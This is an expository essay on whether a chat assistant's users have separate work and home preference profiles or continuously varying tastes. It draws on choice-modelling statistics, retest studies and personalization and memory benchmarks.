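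Extra profiles can't explain why a user chooses an option more often after another option is added. In a latent class or mixed logit model, each option's utility depends only on its own attributes, so adding an option can lower the probability of choosing the existing ones but can't raise it. To capture the increase, a system would have to treat the set of options as part of the context.

If people construct their preferences on the spot, there is no single true taste vector for the sceptic to recover, but the user probably doesn't have a stored home profile either. How the system should treat the variation depends on what people build their preferences from. If being at home reliably makes the user think about relaxing, they will construct much the same preference every evening, and a home profile will predict it well. If the preference depends on which answer appeared first, the system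 could learn the pattern but shouldn't treat it as something the user wants.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. They also warn about *non-attitudes*, answers from people who have no preference but respond because the task requires it. The term comes from public opinion research. In a 1964 study, people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly random answers the second time.

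A random utility model can describe some constructed preferences well. Someone who picks A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on that preference can be reasonable. But the model can't distinguish a user who is torn between two good reasons from one who has no opinion and picks at random. More data could reveal a pattern only in the first user's choices.

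### A test that repeats the same choice

Researchers can test for context-dependent tastes by showing a user the same pair of answers twice, sometimes in the same context and sometimes in two different ones. The work-and-home user picks A with probability 0.953 at work, so two choices at work agree with probability 0.953² + 0.047² = 0.91. If one choice is at work and the other at home, they agree with probability 0.953 × 0.119 + 0.047 × 0.881 = 0.16. Other kinds of user produce different patterns:

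| User | Both choices at work | Both at home | One in each place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate work and home profiles | 91% | 79% | 16% |
| One averaged profile, almost indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One profile, A always leads by 2 | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Prefers A at work, clicks randomly at home | 91% | 50% | 50% |

The last column is the most informative because carelessness can pull agreement toward 50% but not below it. If the two choices are otherwise independent, they agree less than half the time only when the user favors A in one context and B in the other. A single profile then gives the wrong answer in one of the two contexts.

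Researchers can also compare the average agreement within contexts with the agreement across them. The difference equals the squared gap between the two choice probabilities, which is (0.953 − 0.119)² = 0.69 for the work-and-home user. Because the gap is squared, users whose tastes shift in opposite directions don't cancel out when researchers average over them, as they would in a model with one context shift for everybody. A positive difference doesn't prove a reversal, however, since the user who clicks randomly at home has a difference of 0.20.

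The test can detect only the effects of recorded contexts. A user who switched between the two profiles depending on an unrecorded, unpredictable mood would look just like the nearly indifferent user.

Passing the test wouldn't prove that the preference existed before the user met the chatbot, either. Some psychologists hold that people anchor on an arbitrary first value and then stay consistent with it. A user who happened to get long answers in the first week of using the chatbot at work might keep choosing them for years. The system could still predict that user's choices with a work profile.

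### What retests have found

Retests of chatbot preferences are rare, and the most direct one is small. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one response in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had originally called one response much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better.

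These results fit the noise explanation fairly well. Someone with a single fixed profile who picks the better response 80% of the time would repeat their choice at the observed rate of 68%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The logit model also predicts that people will repeat strong preferences more often than weak ones. But two profiles could also produce 68% agreement if some participants' circumstances changed between the two choices, and the study didn't compare repeats in similar and different circumstances.

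The estimates are also imprecise because the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from about 57% to 79%, and it would be wider if it accounted for all the comparisons coming from only ten people. For slight preferences, the interval runs from about 41% to 77%. Random clicking would probably produce a little less than 50% agreement, because participants could also answer "about the same," so it is hard to tell how much information the slight preferences contained.

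The researchers therefore trained and tested their reward model only on the clear preferences, which left 291 of 821 judgments. This makes sense if slight preferences are mostly noise, but it wastes useful data if some of them were consistent within a context and only looked unreliable because the context had changed.

Ghafouri and colleagues found larger inconsistencies in the PRISM conversations. In 44 cases, the same person rated an identical response to an identical prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average difference in these cases was 35 points. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another.

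The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to problems such as careless reading and one to a real opinion that hadn't settled yet. They counted the noncommittal answer as a constructed preference because a reader could see it as either balanced or evasive.

These cases show that large inconsistencies occur but not how often, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment about whether anyone could plausibly have a preference. They doubted this for greetings and thanks, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 generic exchanges as non-attitudes. Tversky and Simonson's work suggests that a user could have a reason to score even a greeting low if a livelier reply appeared beside it.

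The paper also gives a broader figure for PRISM, where 136 of 683 similar pairs (about 20%) received inconsistent scores. But only 65 of those pairs contained the same response. In the others, the person may have preferred one response to the other, so the 20% isn't a retest rate.

In a second data set, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of requests that the researchers judged to have the same meaning. Across three such pairs of requests, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

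The average ratings for those two requests were 80 and 65, so the wording had a systematic effect as well as a random one. Some of the difference may have been reasonable, because ignoring alarms sounds more reckless.

In PluriHarms, leaving out the less consistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This isn't strong evidence that noise is distorting the results, because the measure of consistency doesn't involve repeated ratings. It compares how much a person's scores vary among prompts on one theme with how much they vary among prompts in general. Someone who carefully separates mild from serious requests about privacy would therefore look less consistent than someone who gives them all 90.

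The less consistent annotators also rated harm 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results toward leniency. But removing these people may change verdicts because their standards are more lenient, whether or not their ratings are noisy. The verdicts also came from simulated panels of only five annotators, so one or two people could change the outcome. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

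### Signs that the variation has structure

*Intra-respondent heterogeneity in a stated choice survey on wetland conservation in Belarus* (Hess and Giergiczny, 2015) found that within-person variation was concentrated in a few weights. Carelessness alone should affect all of a person's weights in much the same way. The 206 respondents each made 16 choices among programs to stop shrubs from overrunning a large wetland. The programs differed in how workers would remove the shrubs, how much land they would clear, how much the nature reserve would grow and how much each resident would pay.

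Allowing tastes to differ among people improved the model's log-likelihood by 813.6 units. Adding a within-person layer, like the one in the two-layer mixed logit, improved it by another 9.1. This second gain was statistically significant but tiny in comparison, which supports the sceptic's view that within-person variation is usually minor.

Almost all of the variation within a person was in the weights on removal methods. The weight on controlled burning varied more than twice as much from choice to choice as from person to person, with standard deviations of 0.99 and 0.43. The weights on area, reserve size and cost hardly varied within a person. Hess and Giergiczny also checked for steady changes over the 16 choices, which would have suggested learning or fatigue, and found no clear trend.

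They attribute this to people being unsure about methods they didn't know well. Burning had once been common in the region, but the authorities now restricted it and local media had campaigned against it. When the interviewers asked separately how much people would pay for one program, 66% gave a range instead of an exact amount.

This fits constructed preferences better than separate profiles, since each person made all 16 choices in one interview at home. Hess and Giergiczny also acknowledge that their extra layer may partly capture a more complicated pattern of errors, because the removal methods work almost like labels on the options. If their explanation is right, a chatbot user's choices should be most erratic on unfamiliar attributes, such as whether an answer includes numerical confidence levels, and a second profile would be a poor way to model that uncertainty.

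Kang and Lee (2026), in *Multi-TAP*, studied shoppers whose context changed from one product category to another. In each category, they labeled each shopper's tendency as low, medium or high for price, popularity and customer ratings, relative to the category's other products. These labels often changed between categories. For some pairs of categories within electronics, such as car products and GPS devices, only about 31% of shoppers kept the same price label.

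With three labels, however, chance would produce agreement roughly a third of the time, so at a rate of 31%, a shopper's label in one category barely helps predict their label in the other. Tastes that depend entirely on the category could produce that result, but so could labels based on a few haphazard purchases.

Kang and Lee could tell preference from noise by randomly splitting each shopper's record within a category and labeling the two halves separately. If the halves' labels agreed 70% of the time and labels from different categories only 31%, that would be good evidence that people's tastes differ by category. If the halves' labels also agreed only about a third of the time, the labels would be mostly noise.

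The Copenhagen cyclists' preferences changed with the weather, which is firmer evidence of structure because there is no obvious reason why careless mistakes would vary with rain. But most of these changes only made a dislike stronger or weaker, so a single profile could often still identify the best option.

### The data that chat assistants would need

None of these studies repeated the same comparison both within one context and across two. To do this for chat assistants, researchers could recruit people who use one at work and at home. Each participant would first judge a set of response pairs at work. A week later, they would judge half of the pairs again at work and the other half at home. A second group would start at home. Using the same delay for both halves prevents memory of the earlier answers from inflating agreement in one half more than in the other.

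Participants would need to be in the real setting, since asking them to imagine an evening at home would only measure what they believe they prefer there. They should report where they are and what they are doing before seeing the responses, so that their choice can't influence the description. The questions should be ones they might ask in both places, like the one about heat pumps. A "no preference" button would help catch non-attitudes. Reversing the order of the responses on some repeats would show how much of the disagreement comes from presentation order.

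The within-context half of this design is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Their most thorough version repeats 20% to 30% of the items after one or two weeks and also tests reworded items. They don't propose changing the participant's circumstances, so researchers would have to add the across-context repeats themselves.

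If 200 people each repeated four comparisons in the same context and four in the other, researchers would have 800 repeats within contexts and 800 across them, roughly enough to distinguish a difference of five percentage points from chance. They would also need to look at individuals, because averages can hide a minority who switch. Suppose a fifth of users were like the work-and-home user and the rest preferred A by 2 in both contexts. Overall agreement would be 80% within contexts and 66% across them. Agreement across contexts would be well above 50% even though one user in five reverses their preference.

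How hard it is to tell preference from noise for a single user depends on how strong the preferences are. For the work-and-home user, the pattern would show in about 20 repeats. Someone who picks A 60% of the time at work and 40% at home would make the same choice twice 52% of the time within a context and 48% of the time across contexts, and would never supply enough repeats to prove that they switch. But A leads by 0.4 in utility at work and trails by 0.4 at home, so always serving A would lose this user only 0.2 per occasion on average.

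## Can choice data tell separate profiles from a continuum?

If repeated comparisons show that a user's tastes differ between occasions, the cause could be two fixed profiles or tastes that shift gradually. A developer's ability to tell which is true depends more on what the log records about each choice than on how many choices it contains.

### What one choice per occasion reveals

If the log holds one choice between A and B from each occasion and doesn't record the context, it shows only how often the work-and-home user picks A on average, which is 53.6% of the time. Two equally common profiles, in which A's lead in utility is 3 and −2, produce that share. A normal distribution of leads with a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 2.5, which allows every preference in between, also produces it, as does a single fixed lead of 0.14. More records of the same kind would make the estimate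 of that share more precise but wouldn't help distinguish these explanations.

### What breaks the tie

Several choices from one session help, provided the user's tastes stay the same during the session. With the two profiles, the user makes the same choice twice in 85% of sessions. The bell curve above predicts only 74%, so data on repeated choices would soon rule it out. But a wider curve, with a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 5, matches both the 53.6% and the 85%.

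That wider curve describes a very different user. On about a third of occasions, one answer leads by more than 5, whereas the user's real leads never exceed 3. Yet the two models forecast the second choice in a session equally well. After one choice of A, both give another A a probability of 0.86. With four choices per session, they begin to separate:

| Four choices in one session | Two profiles | Wide bell curve |
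|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 71.3% | 72.7% |
| Three of one, one of the other | 24.8% | 19.6% |
| Two of each | 3.9% | 7.7% |

The curve produces more even splits because it includes occasions on which the user is nearly indifferent. The direction of the uneven splits also helps tell the two models apart. The home preference is weaker, so the two profiles produce one A and three Bs about twice as often as three As and one B, while the curve produces both about equally often. Even so, it would take about 90 such sessions, on average, before the user's choices were 20 times as probable under the two profiles as under the curve, and longer if the developer kept refitting the curve.

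Another way to break the tie is to vary the attributes. Suppose some comparisons use answers that differ half as much in detail and warmth as A and B do, as A and the blend C do, and others use answers that differ twice as much. The user then picks the more detailed answer this often:

| Difference between the answers | Two profiles | Bell curve (mean 0.27, standard deviation 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
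| Half as large | 54.3% | 52.6% |
| Same as A and B | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Twice as large | 50.8% | 54.1% |

When the answers differ greatly, the user picks the detailed one almost every time at work and almost never at home, so the share of detailed picks approaches one half. Under the bell curve, it approaches the share of occasions on which the user prefers detail even slightly, about 54%. These gaps are small. At the largest difference, the gap is 3.3 points, and it would take about 900 single choices for that to be twice the standard error. Hess and Train (2011), in *Recovery of inter- and intra-personal heterogeneity using mixed logit models*, warn that mixed logit needs larger samples than researchers commonly assume, and that the right pattern of tastes is especially hard to recover when tastes vary within a person.

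Recording the context of each choice helps much more. If each choice is labeled work or home, a few dozen choices are enough to tell a 95% share for A at work from a 12% share at home. But a label with two values yields two averages even if tastes vary by degrees within each place. To test whether "home" is one profile, a developer could record a graded variable, such as the formality of the audience, or compare repeated choices under the same label. If home is a single profile in which A has a 12% share, two choices at home agree 79% of the time. Higher agreement between choices made on the same evening would suggest that evenings differ from one another.

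With enough data, repeated choices among options with varied attributes can reveal separate clusters of tastes. In *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models*, Vij and Krueger (2017) simulated 1,000 car buyers who each made ten choices among three cars. The cars differed on five attributes, and the buyers' tastes clustered around three points. A model with 3,125 classes spread over a grid of possible tastes recovered the three peaks on every attribute. A model that assumed tastes followed bell-shaped distributions (or, for the two cost weights, that their logarithms did) missed the peaks entirely, though it estimated average tastes about as well. Hardly any single user will supply the 10,000 choices used here, so a developer would have to pool the records of many users and assume that their tastes vary in similar ways.

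### When mixtures of Bradley-Terry models can be recovered

One version of the problem leaves out attributes, and each profile gives every item a utility score. For this version, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models over at least five items is *generically identifiable*. This means that the exact probabilities of each item beating each other item almost always determine both profiles' scores and the mixture weights, apart from swapping the profiles' names. There are exceptions, such as two profiles with identical scores, where any weights fit, but randomly drawn scores would hit one with probability zero.

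Two items can't be enough, because they supply only one probability for three unknowns. In general, n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair supplies one probability. Each of the two profiles has n − 1 free scores, since one item can serve as the zero point, and the mixture weight brings the total to 2n − 1 unknowns.

| Items | Known probabilities | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
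| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |

Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution when the equations are nonlinear. Zhang and colleagues needed algebraic geometry, with a computer check of one concrete case, to show that the solution is unique.

Richer records reduce the number of items needed, and four are enough if each record contains a choice among three items or a full ranking. Earlier methods for recovering mixtures mostly relied on several comparisons known to come from the same component. A session supplies such comparisons if the user's tastes stay the same throughout it. Despite this progress, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe such mixtures as "notoriously difficult to analyze" in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*.

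The theorem assumes unlimited data, exactly two profiles and items that recur in many comparisons. A chatbot seldom offers the same five responses repeatedly, so a developer would have to describe responses by their attributes. This reduces the number of unknowns. If two profiles each weigh detail and warmth, the developer has to estimate only four weights and one mixture share, however many responses the user compares.

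A bigger limitation is that the theorem only distinguishes two-profile mixtures from each other, not from a continuum. A normal distribution of the utilities of five items has 14 free parameters (four means and ten variances and covariances) to fit ten known probabilities, so it may well reproduce shares that came from two profiles.

### Choosing the number of profiles

In practice, researchers fit several models and compare them. The usual measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to all the recorded choices. Extra classes can always raise it, so researchers often use *information criteria*, which penalize each parameter. Lower values are better:

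AIC = 2 × (number of parameters) − 2 × log-likelihood

BIC = ln(sample size) × (number of parameters) − 2 × log-likelihood

Researchers can also score a model on choices they kept out of the estimation. Vij and Krueger did both with data on 30,166 journeys to work or school in the San Francisco Bay Area by 17,700 people, and held out another 3,440 journeys by 1,967 others:

| Model | Parameters | AIC | BIC | Held-out log-likelihood |
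|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit with traveler traits | 28 | 20,289 | 20,507 | −1,066 |
| Continuous mixture (normal) | 36 | 15,026 | 15,306 | −803 |
| 2,048 classes | 2,090 | 18,768 | 35,031 | −780 |

Both criteria clearly favor the continuous mixture, but the class model forecast the held-out journeys better. Nearly all of the class model's parameters are the classes' shares of the population, and BIC adds a penalty of about 9.8 for each one. The held-out score suggests that this penalty was far too heavy for this kind of model.

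The 2,048 classes are points on a grid with two possible values for each of three travel-mode constants and four for each of four travel-time weights (2³ × 4⁴ = 2,048). With that many classes, the grid works much like a continuous distribution whose shape the data determine, so these results don't mean that travelers come in 2,048 types. The grid can also represent correlations among the weights, which the normal mixture in this comparison left out. Its 23-point lead may therefore come partly from correlations, and it is small next to the 263 points that the normal mixture gained over plain logit.

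A *Dirichlet process* avoids fixing the number of classes beforehand. It is a prior over an unlimited list of classes that puts most of the weight on a few and allows more as the data accumulate. Krueger, Vij and Rashidi (2018), in *A Dirichlet Process Mixture Model of Discrete Choice*, applied it to 3,579 choices between two routes by 455 German drivers. Among ordinary latent class models, the best had six classes by BIC and 14 by AIC. The BIC values for five, six and seven classes were within 1.2 points of each other, so BIC barely distinguished them.

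In ten-fold cross-validation, which holds out a tenth of the sample at a time, the average log-likelihoods were:

| Model | Held-out log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Plain logit | −171.9 |
| Continuous mixtures | −152.5 (normal) and −152.8 (lognormal) |
| Six classes | −151.6 |
| Fourteen classes | −149.1 |
| Dirichlet process | −147.8 |

Here too, most of the improvement, about 19 points, came from letting tastes vary at all. The best discrete model gained less than five more points, a relative increase of only about 1.3% in the probability of a typical held-out choice.

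A developer who found 40 classes in a user's log with such a model would also learn little about how many separate profiles the user has. When Krueger and colleagues simulated people whose tastes had one, two or three peaks, the Dirichlet process used between 41 and 46 classes each time. Together, the classes matched the overall shape of the distribution, but individual classes didn't necessarily fall on the peaks.

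Both studies are about differences among people and hold each person's tastes fixed. The travelers made about two choices each on average and the drivers about eight, far too few to reveal several profiles within one person. The method of comparing models on held-out choices still applies to a single user, as does the warning that different criteria can lead to very different numbers of classes.

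### Why a better fit may not mean better forecasts

Even a large improvement in fit can be useless for some forecasts. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2026) give a simple example in *Model fit vs prediction performance*. Half the people in a population pick the first of two options nine times in ten, and the other half pick it one time in ten. For a single choice by a stranger, a mixture of the two types and a model without types both give the first option a probability of 0.5. The mixture improves only predictions about how one person's choices relate to each other. It gives a probability of 0.82 that a person will make the same choice twice, while the model without types gives 0.5.

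The difference comes from two ways of writing the likelihood:

panel likelihood = average over tastes of [ product over t of P(choice t | tastes) ]

cross-sectional likelihood = product over t of [ average over tastes of P(choice t | tastes) ]

The panel and cross-sectional likelihoods have the same form as the person-level and occasion-level latent class models. Researchers usually fit mixtures by maximizing the panel likelihood, but then tend to use them to forecast single choices by people whose earlier choices they ignore or don't know. The cross-sectional likelihood measures how well a mixture makes such forecasts.

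If someone picks the first option twice, the panel likelihood is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, and the cross-sectional likelihood is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The panel likelihood also equals 0.5 × 0.82, the forecast probability of the first choice without any history times that of the second choice given the first. Hess and van Cranenburgh prove that the panel likelihood factors this way for any number of choices and any mixing distribution. It therefore measures how well the model forecasts each choice from the person's earlier ones.

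This lets them split a mixture's gain in log-likelihood over the same model without mixing into two parts:

fit gain = consistency + realized heterogeneity

*Consistency* is the panel log-likelihood minus the cross-sectional log-likelihood at the same estimates. It measures how well the model captures the similarity among a person's choices. *Realized heterogeneity* is the improvement in forecasting choices one at a time, without using the person's choice history.

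Hess and van Cranenburgh measured both parts in two data sets. In one, 373 people made 11,022 trips by car, bus, rail, taxi, bicycle or on foot, which a phone app recorded. In the other, 2,147 people in the UK made six choices each about COVID-19 vaccines. The researchers fitted seven mixtures to each data set, including three without personal traits:

| Data and model | Fit gain | Consistency | Realized heterogeneity |
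|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, mixed logit | 986 | 1,114 | −128 |
| Travel, three latent classes | 684 | 717 | −32 |
| Travel, flexible mixing distribution | 1,057 | 1,071 | −14 |
| Vaccines, mixed logit | 1,475 | 1,375 | 100 |
| Vaccines, three latent classes | 1,280 | 1,225 | 55 |
| Vaccines, flexible mixing distribution | 1,640 | 1,501 | 139 |

Consistency made up more than 90% of the gain in all fourteen mixtures. On the travel data, it made up more than 100%, so the mixtures were worse than plain logit at forecasting single choices. Mixed logit also did worse on held-out people, although it fit the estimation data 986 points better. It gave the travel mode they actually chose an average probability of 0.739, compared with 0.778 for plain logit.

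A mixture can do worse than plain logit, even though it includes plain logit as a special case, because the spread of the mixing distribution determines both how much people differ and how strongly each person's choices resemble one another. People in the travel data stuck to the same mode more than the assumed distribution of stable tastes could explain. For instance, someone who drives to work usually drives home too. To reproduce this persistence, the panel fit widened the spread of tastes for particular modes. The standard deviation for the bus was 2.7, compared with almost zero in the same model fitted to single choices. The single-choice version gave the held-out choices a probability of 0.781, slightly better than plain logit.

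Chance doesn't explain the distortion. When Hess and van Cranenburgh simulated travelers who did have stable tastes of the assumed form, the panel fit lost about 34 log-likelihood points on single choices, compared with 242 in the corresponding real data. The mixed logit did better than plain logit on single choices when there were few trips per person, but fell behind once there were somewhere between ten and 15. Simple habit doesn't fully explain the distortion either. In a separate trial, adding each person's previous choice to the model removed only about a fifth of the consistency and raised the loss to 440 points.

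A user whose tastes change between contexts would cause the opposite distortion. That person's choices would resemble one another less than fixed tastes imply, so the panel fit would estimate a narrower spread of tastes across people. A fit to single choices would instead count the changes within each person as differences among people. Neither estimate shows how much one user's tastes vary.

Some held-out scores may also be higher for models that capture how consistent each person's choices are. In the San Francisco study, the normal mixture's gain over plain logit was 0.076 per journey for held-out travelers, close to the 0.087 in estimation. Since realized heterogeneity is usually small, this suggests that Vij and Krueger scored each traveler's journeys together. If so, their result supports using many classes to describe sequences of choices, but not necessarily to predict a stranger's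 next choice.

Mixtures had one clear success without history. The last vaccine question gave everyone the same choice, with unusually long waits for the free vaccines and unusually high fees for the paid ones. The mixed logit correctly predicted that 72% would choose a free vaccine, while the model without mixing predicted 83%. One question is weak evidence, but it suggests that the distribution of tastes may matter more when a system offers something unlike its past options.

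### What a user's history changes

The ranking of the models reversed when the forecasts could use a person's earlier choices. A *conditional forecast* starts from the estimated distribution of tastes, gives more weight to tastes that make the person's past choices likely, and then averages the predictions. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Flexibility without foresight*, an earlier version of their paper, had already identified this as the one exception to their finding that mixtures don't help forecasting. For the last four trips of people in the estimation sample, the newer version reports these average probabilities of the mode actually chosen:

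| Model | Without the person's history | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| Three latent classes | 0.762 | 0.825 |
| Flexible mixing distribution | 0.757 | 0.855 |
| Mixed logit | 0.735 | 0.857 |

Plain logit can't use the history because it has only one taste vector. The mixed logit gains 12 percentage points from the history and goes from last to first. For people new to the system, one observed trip improves its forecasts by about six points, and three trips improve them by nine. After about 20 choices, further ones add very little. The pattern is the same in the vaccine data, where the mixed logit rises from 0.33 to 0.46 after five choices and the three-class model reaches only 0.41.

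This is some evidence for a continuum, or at least against having very few classes, because three types can't describe an individual as closely as a continuous distribution can. The shape of the distribution mattered much less. On the travel data, the mixed logit and the flexible mixing distribution were 71 points apart in fit, but their conditional forecasts differed by less than 0.01. A developer who has a user's history probably doesn't need to know whether tastes across users are smoothly distributed or clustered, as long as the model allows enough variety.

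A chat assistant with a stored history is in this favorable position, so its developer should compare models by how well they predict a user's next choice from earlier ones. Testing only on users the model has not seen before could make a useful mixture look worthless. For a new user, a mixture should help little at first, but the assistant should learn quickly from the first few choices. The gains may well be smaller for chatbots than for travel, where people usually return by the same mode they took on the way out and many have few practical alternatives.

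However, these forecasts treat each person's tastes as fixed, so for a long record split equally between work and home, the forecast for A is about 0.536 every time. More history only reduces the uncertainty around this unhelpful figure. To do better, the system would need to use the similarity among choices made in the same context.

One remedy is to apply the panel formula to sessions instead of people, averaging over tastes once for each session. With the two profiles, the forecast for A then starts each session at 0.536, rises to 0.86 after one choice of A, and reaches 0.94 after two. The long record still shows which profiles this user tends to have and how common each one is.

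A developer could test whether a real user's choices depend on the session by predicting the later choices in held-out sessions in two ways, once from the user's whole record and once with extra weight on earlier choices from the same session. If the extra weight improves the predictions, the session contains information that the whole-record forecast misses. That information may not reflect a change in preferences, since all the questions in a session may concern the same bug. The developer should therefore include the topic of each request in the model before attributing any remaining similarity among a session's choices to a work or home profile.

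### Whether within-person variation improves prediction

*Evaluating the predictive abilities of mixed logit models* (2021), the journal version of the note by Krüger and colleagues, finds, as the note did, that modeling a person's changing tastes with a separate random deviation for each choice does not significantly improve predictions over a standard mixed logit, even when tastes vary a great deal within each person. This held on both simulated and real data and with many choices per person, and the extra layer made estimation take at least seven times as long.

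The model's structure largely explains this result. Each deviation is drawn independently, so a user's earlier choices don't help predict the next deviation. Hess and van Cranenburgh describe the extra layer as adding variation but not consistency.

The finding is good evidence against adding purely random variation to a system that predicts choices, but it only weakly supports the view that a single profile is enough. Tastes that really switch between work and home would produce the same null result if the model neither included location nor linked choices within a session. Including context in the model can improve prediction. On the Copenhagen cycling data, *Context-aware Bayesian Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* reports slightly better held-out forecasts than standard mixed logits, both with and without the cyclist's own history.

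## Can a system tell which preference applies now?

Even when a user is known to have different tastes at work and at home, the system must work out which to follow for each new request. A latent class model needs the context to weight its profiles, and a context-aware mixed logit needs it to shift the taste vector. If the system gets the context wrong, either model will give a poor answer, however well it describes the user.

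The work-and-home example shows roughly how accurate this step has to be. Let q be the probability that the system identifies the context correctly, in either setting. If it serves A when it infers work and B when it infers home, the user's average utility is 2.5q − 1. A perfect system gives 1.5, and one that is right 80% of the time gives 1.0. At 60%, the average is 0.5, the same as with a single profile that always serves A, so below 60% the user is worse off with two profiles than with one.

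To reach a good q, the system has to store each preference with its context, notice the context of the new request, and write a response that fits it. If each step works 85% of the time, independently, and any failure leads to a wrong answer, only 61% of the answers are right, which barely justifies the second profile. The system also has to recognize when the context is missing, so it can ask or hedge. MiCRo's tests avoided most of these difficulties by stating the context in the prompt.

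In current chat assistants, a language model usually serves as the gate. The developer puts notes about the user into the prompt, and the model selects which ones to use. Most of the evidence therefore comes from tests of how well language models use such notes.

### Keeping the context with the preference

The CUPID benchmark gives the model full conversations instead of notes. Each of its 756 histories contains eight earlier conversations between a simulated user and an assistant. In each one, the user's opening request mentions some context, such as a collaborator or a tool, and the user then hints at a preference through feedback until the assistant satisfies it. One such preference is for instructions broken into small numbered steps, with a check after each major section. A new request then mentions one of the same people or tools, and the model must infer the preference that goes with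 it.

In a third of the histories, the user held the opposite preference in a different context, as the work-and-home user does. In another third, the user held the opposite preference in the same context but has since changed their mind. A system that always follows the most recent conversation would handle the users who changed their minds, but could fail those who switch between contexts.

Kim and colleagues used a language model to split each true preference into separate requirements, about three on average, and to compare them with the requirements the tested model had inferred. Each of the ten models found less than 65% of the true requirements (recall), and less than half of the requirements it inferred were correct for the present context (precision). The task was easy in one respect, because every request named its context.

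The tested models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to how current systems perform. Models that inferred preferences well also tended to write responses that satisfied them, with a correlation of 0.76. Kim and colleagues think this suggests that good personalization depends on inference, but more capable models would probably do better at both tasks anyway.

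An assistant with months of history often works from extracted notes instead of rereading everything, and the extraction can lose the context. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) measures this loss with a benchmark called TANGLE. It contains 541 conflicts in what an assistant remembers about 40 invented people. In 193, a preference depends on context. Another 121 involve habits that keep reversing, and 227 involve sources that disagree, such as two versions of a custody plan.

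One of the invented people is Greg, a seasonal firefighter who usually drinks on weekends and abstains on weeknights. But he drank on a Wednesday when he had Thursday off, and he turned down drinks on a Friday before an early equipment check. His choice depends on whether he has to work the next morning. A memory system that stored only "drinks on weekends" would give bad advice on some Fridays.

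Yang and colleagues turned these facts into 57 to 70 conversations per person and ran them through four memory systems. They then checked whether the notes that each system returned still contained the whole conflict:

| Memory system | Conflicts kept in full |
|---|---|
| Letta | 91.7% |
| Mem0 | 69.1% |
| A-mem | 47.0% |
| MemOS | 46.2% |

These rates cover all three kinds of conflict. When the notes preserved the whole conflict, the language models detected and explained it about equally well regardless of which memory system had supplied the notes, so most of the difference between systems arose during extraction. For the work-and-home user, the risk is that extraction drops the words "at home" and leaves a note that reads "prefers short, friendly answers." Nothing in that note would indicate that the preference might not apply at work.

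### Following preferences too eagerly

A model that remembers all of a user's preferences can still answer badly if it applies every one of them to every task. A user may enjoy jokes and emojis in everyday chat but not want them in a letter asking a court clerk for more time. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,950 such cases, built by combining ten invented users, each with five preferences, with 39 formal writing tasks like applying for a bank loan. The preferences cover the assistant's role, format, tone, use of markers such as emojis, and what to call the user. On average, fewer than two of the five suit the task.

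Three of the researchers independently labeled which preferences suited each task, and the team kept only the cases on which all three agreed. Here is how often four of the ten models applied the preferences, with the standard prompt and with an added instruction to use only those that suited the task:

| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable, with instruction | Unsuitable, with instruction |
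|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 85% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 85% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% | 85% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 87% | 22% |

All ten models could list every stored preference when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain the errors. The models put a comedian's jokes into a rental history and formatted the details of a legal dispute as a school newsletter. Emojis and nicknames were the hardest to suppress. The unwanted preferences sometimes also made the work worse. Gemini 3 Pro's average score for completing the task fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 5 when its memory contained preferences, although GPT-5.2's didn't fall.

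Yoon and colleagues conclude that models that follow preferences more also over-apply them more, as if they adjusted only the overall strength of personalization. The comparison between models is weak evidence for this. Across all ten models, the correlation between the rates of applying suitable and unsuitable preferences is about 0.5, but it falls below 0.1 without Mistral 7B, a small model that had the lowest rate of each. The four models in the table applied suitable preferences almost equally often, but applied unsuitable ones at rates ranging from 41% to 86%.

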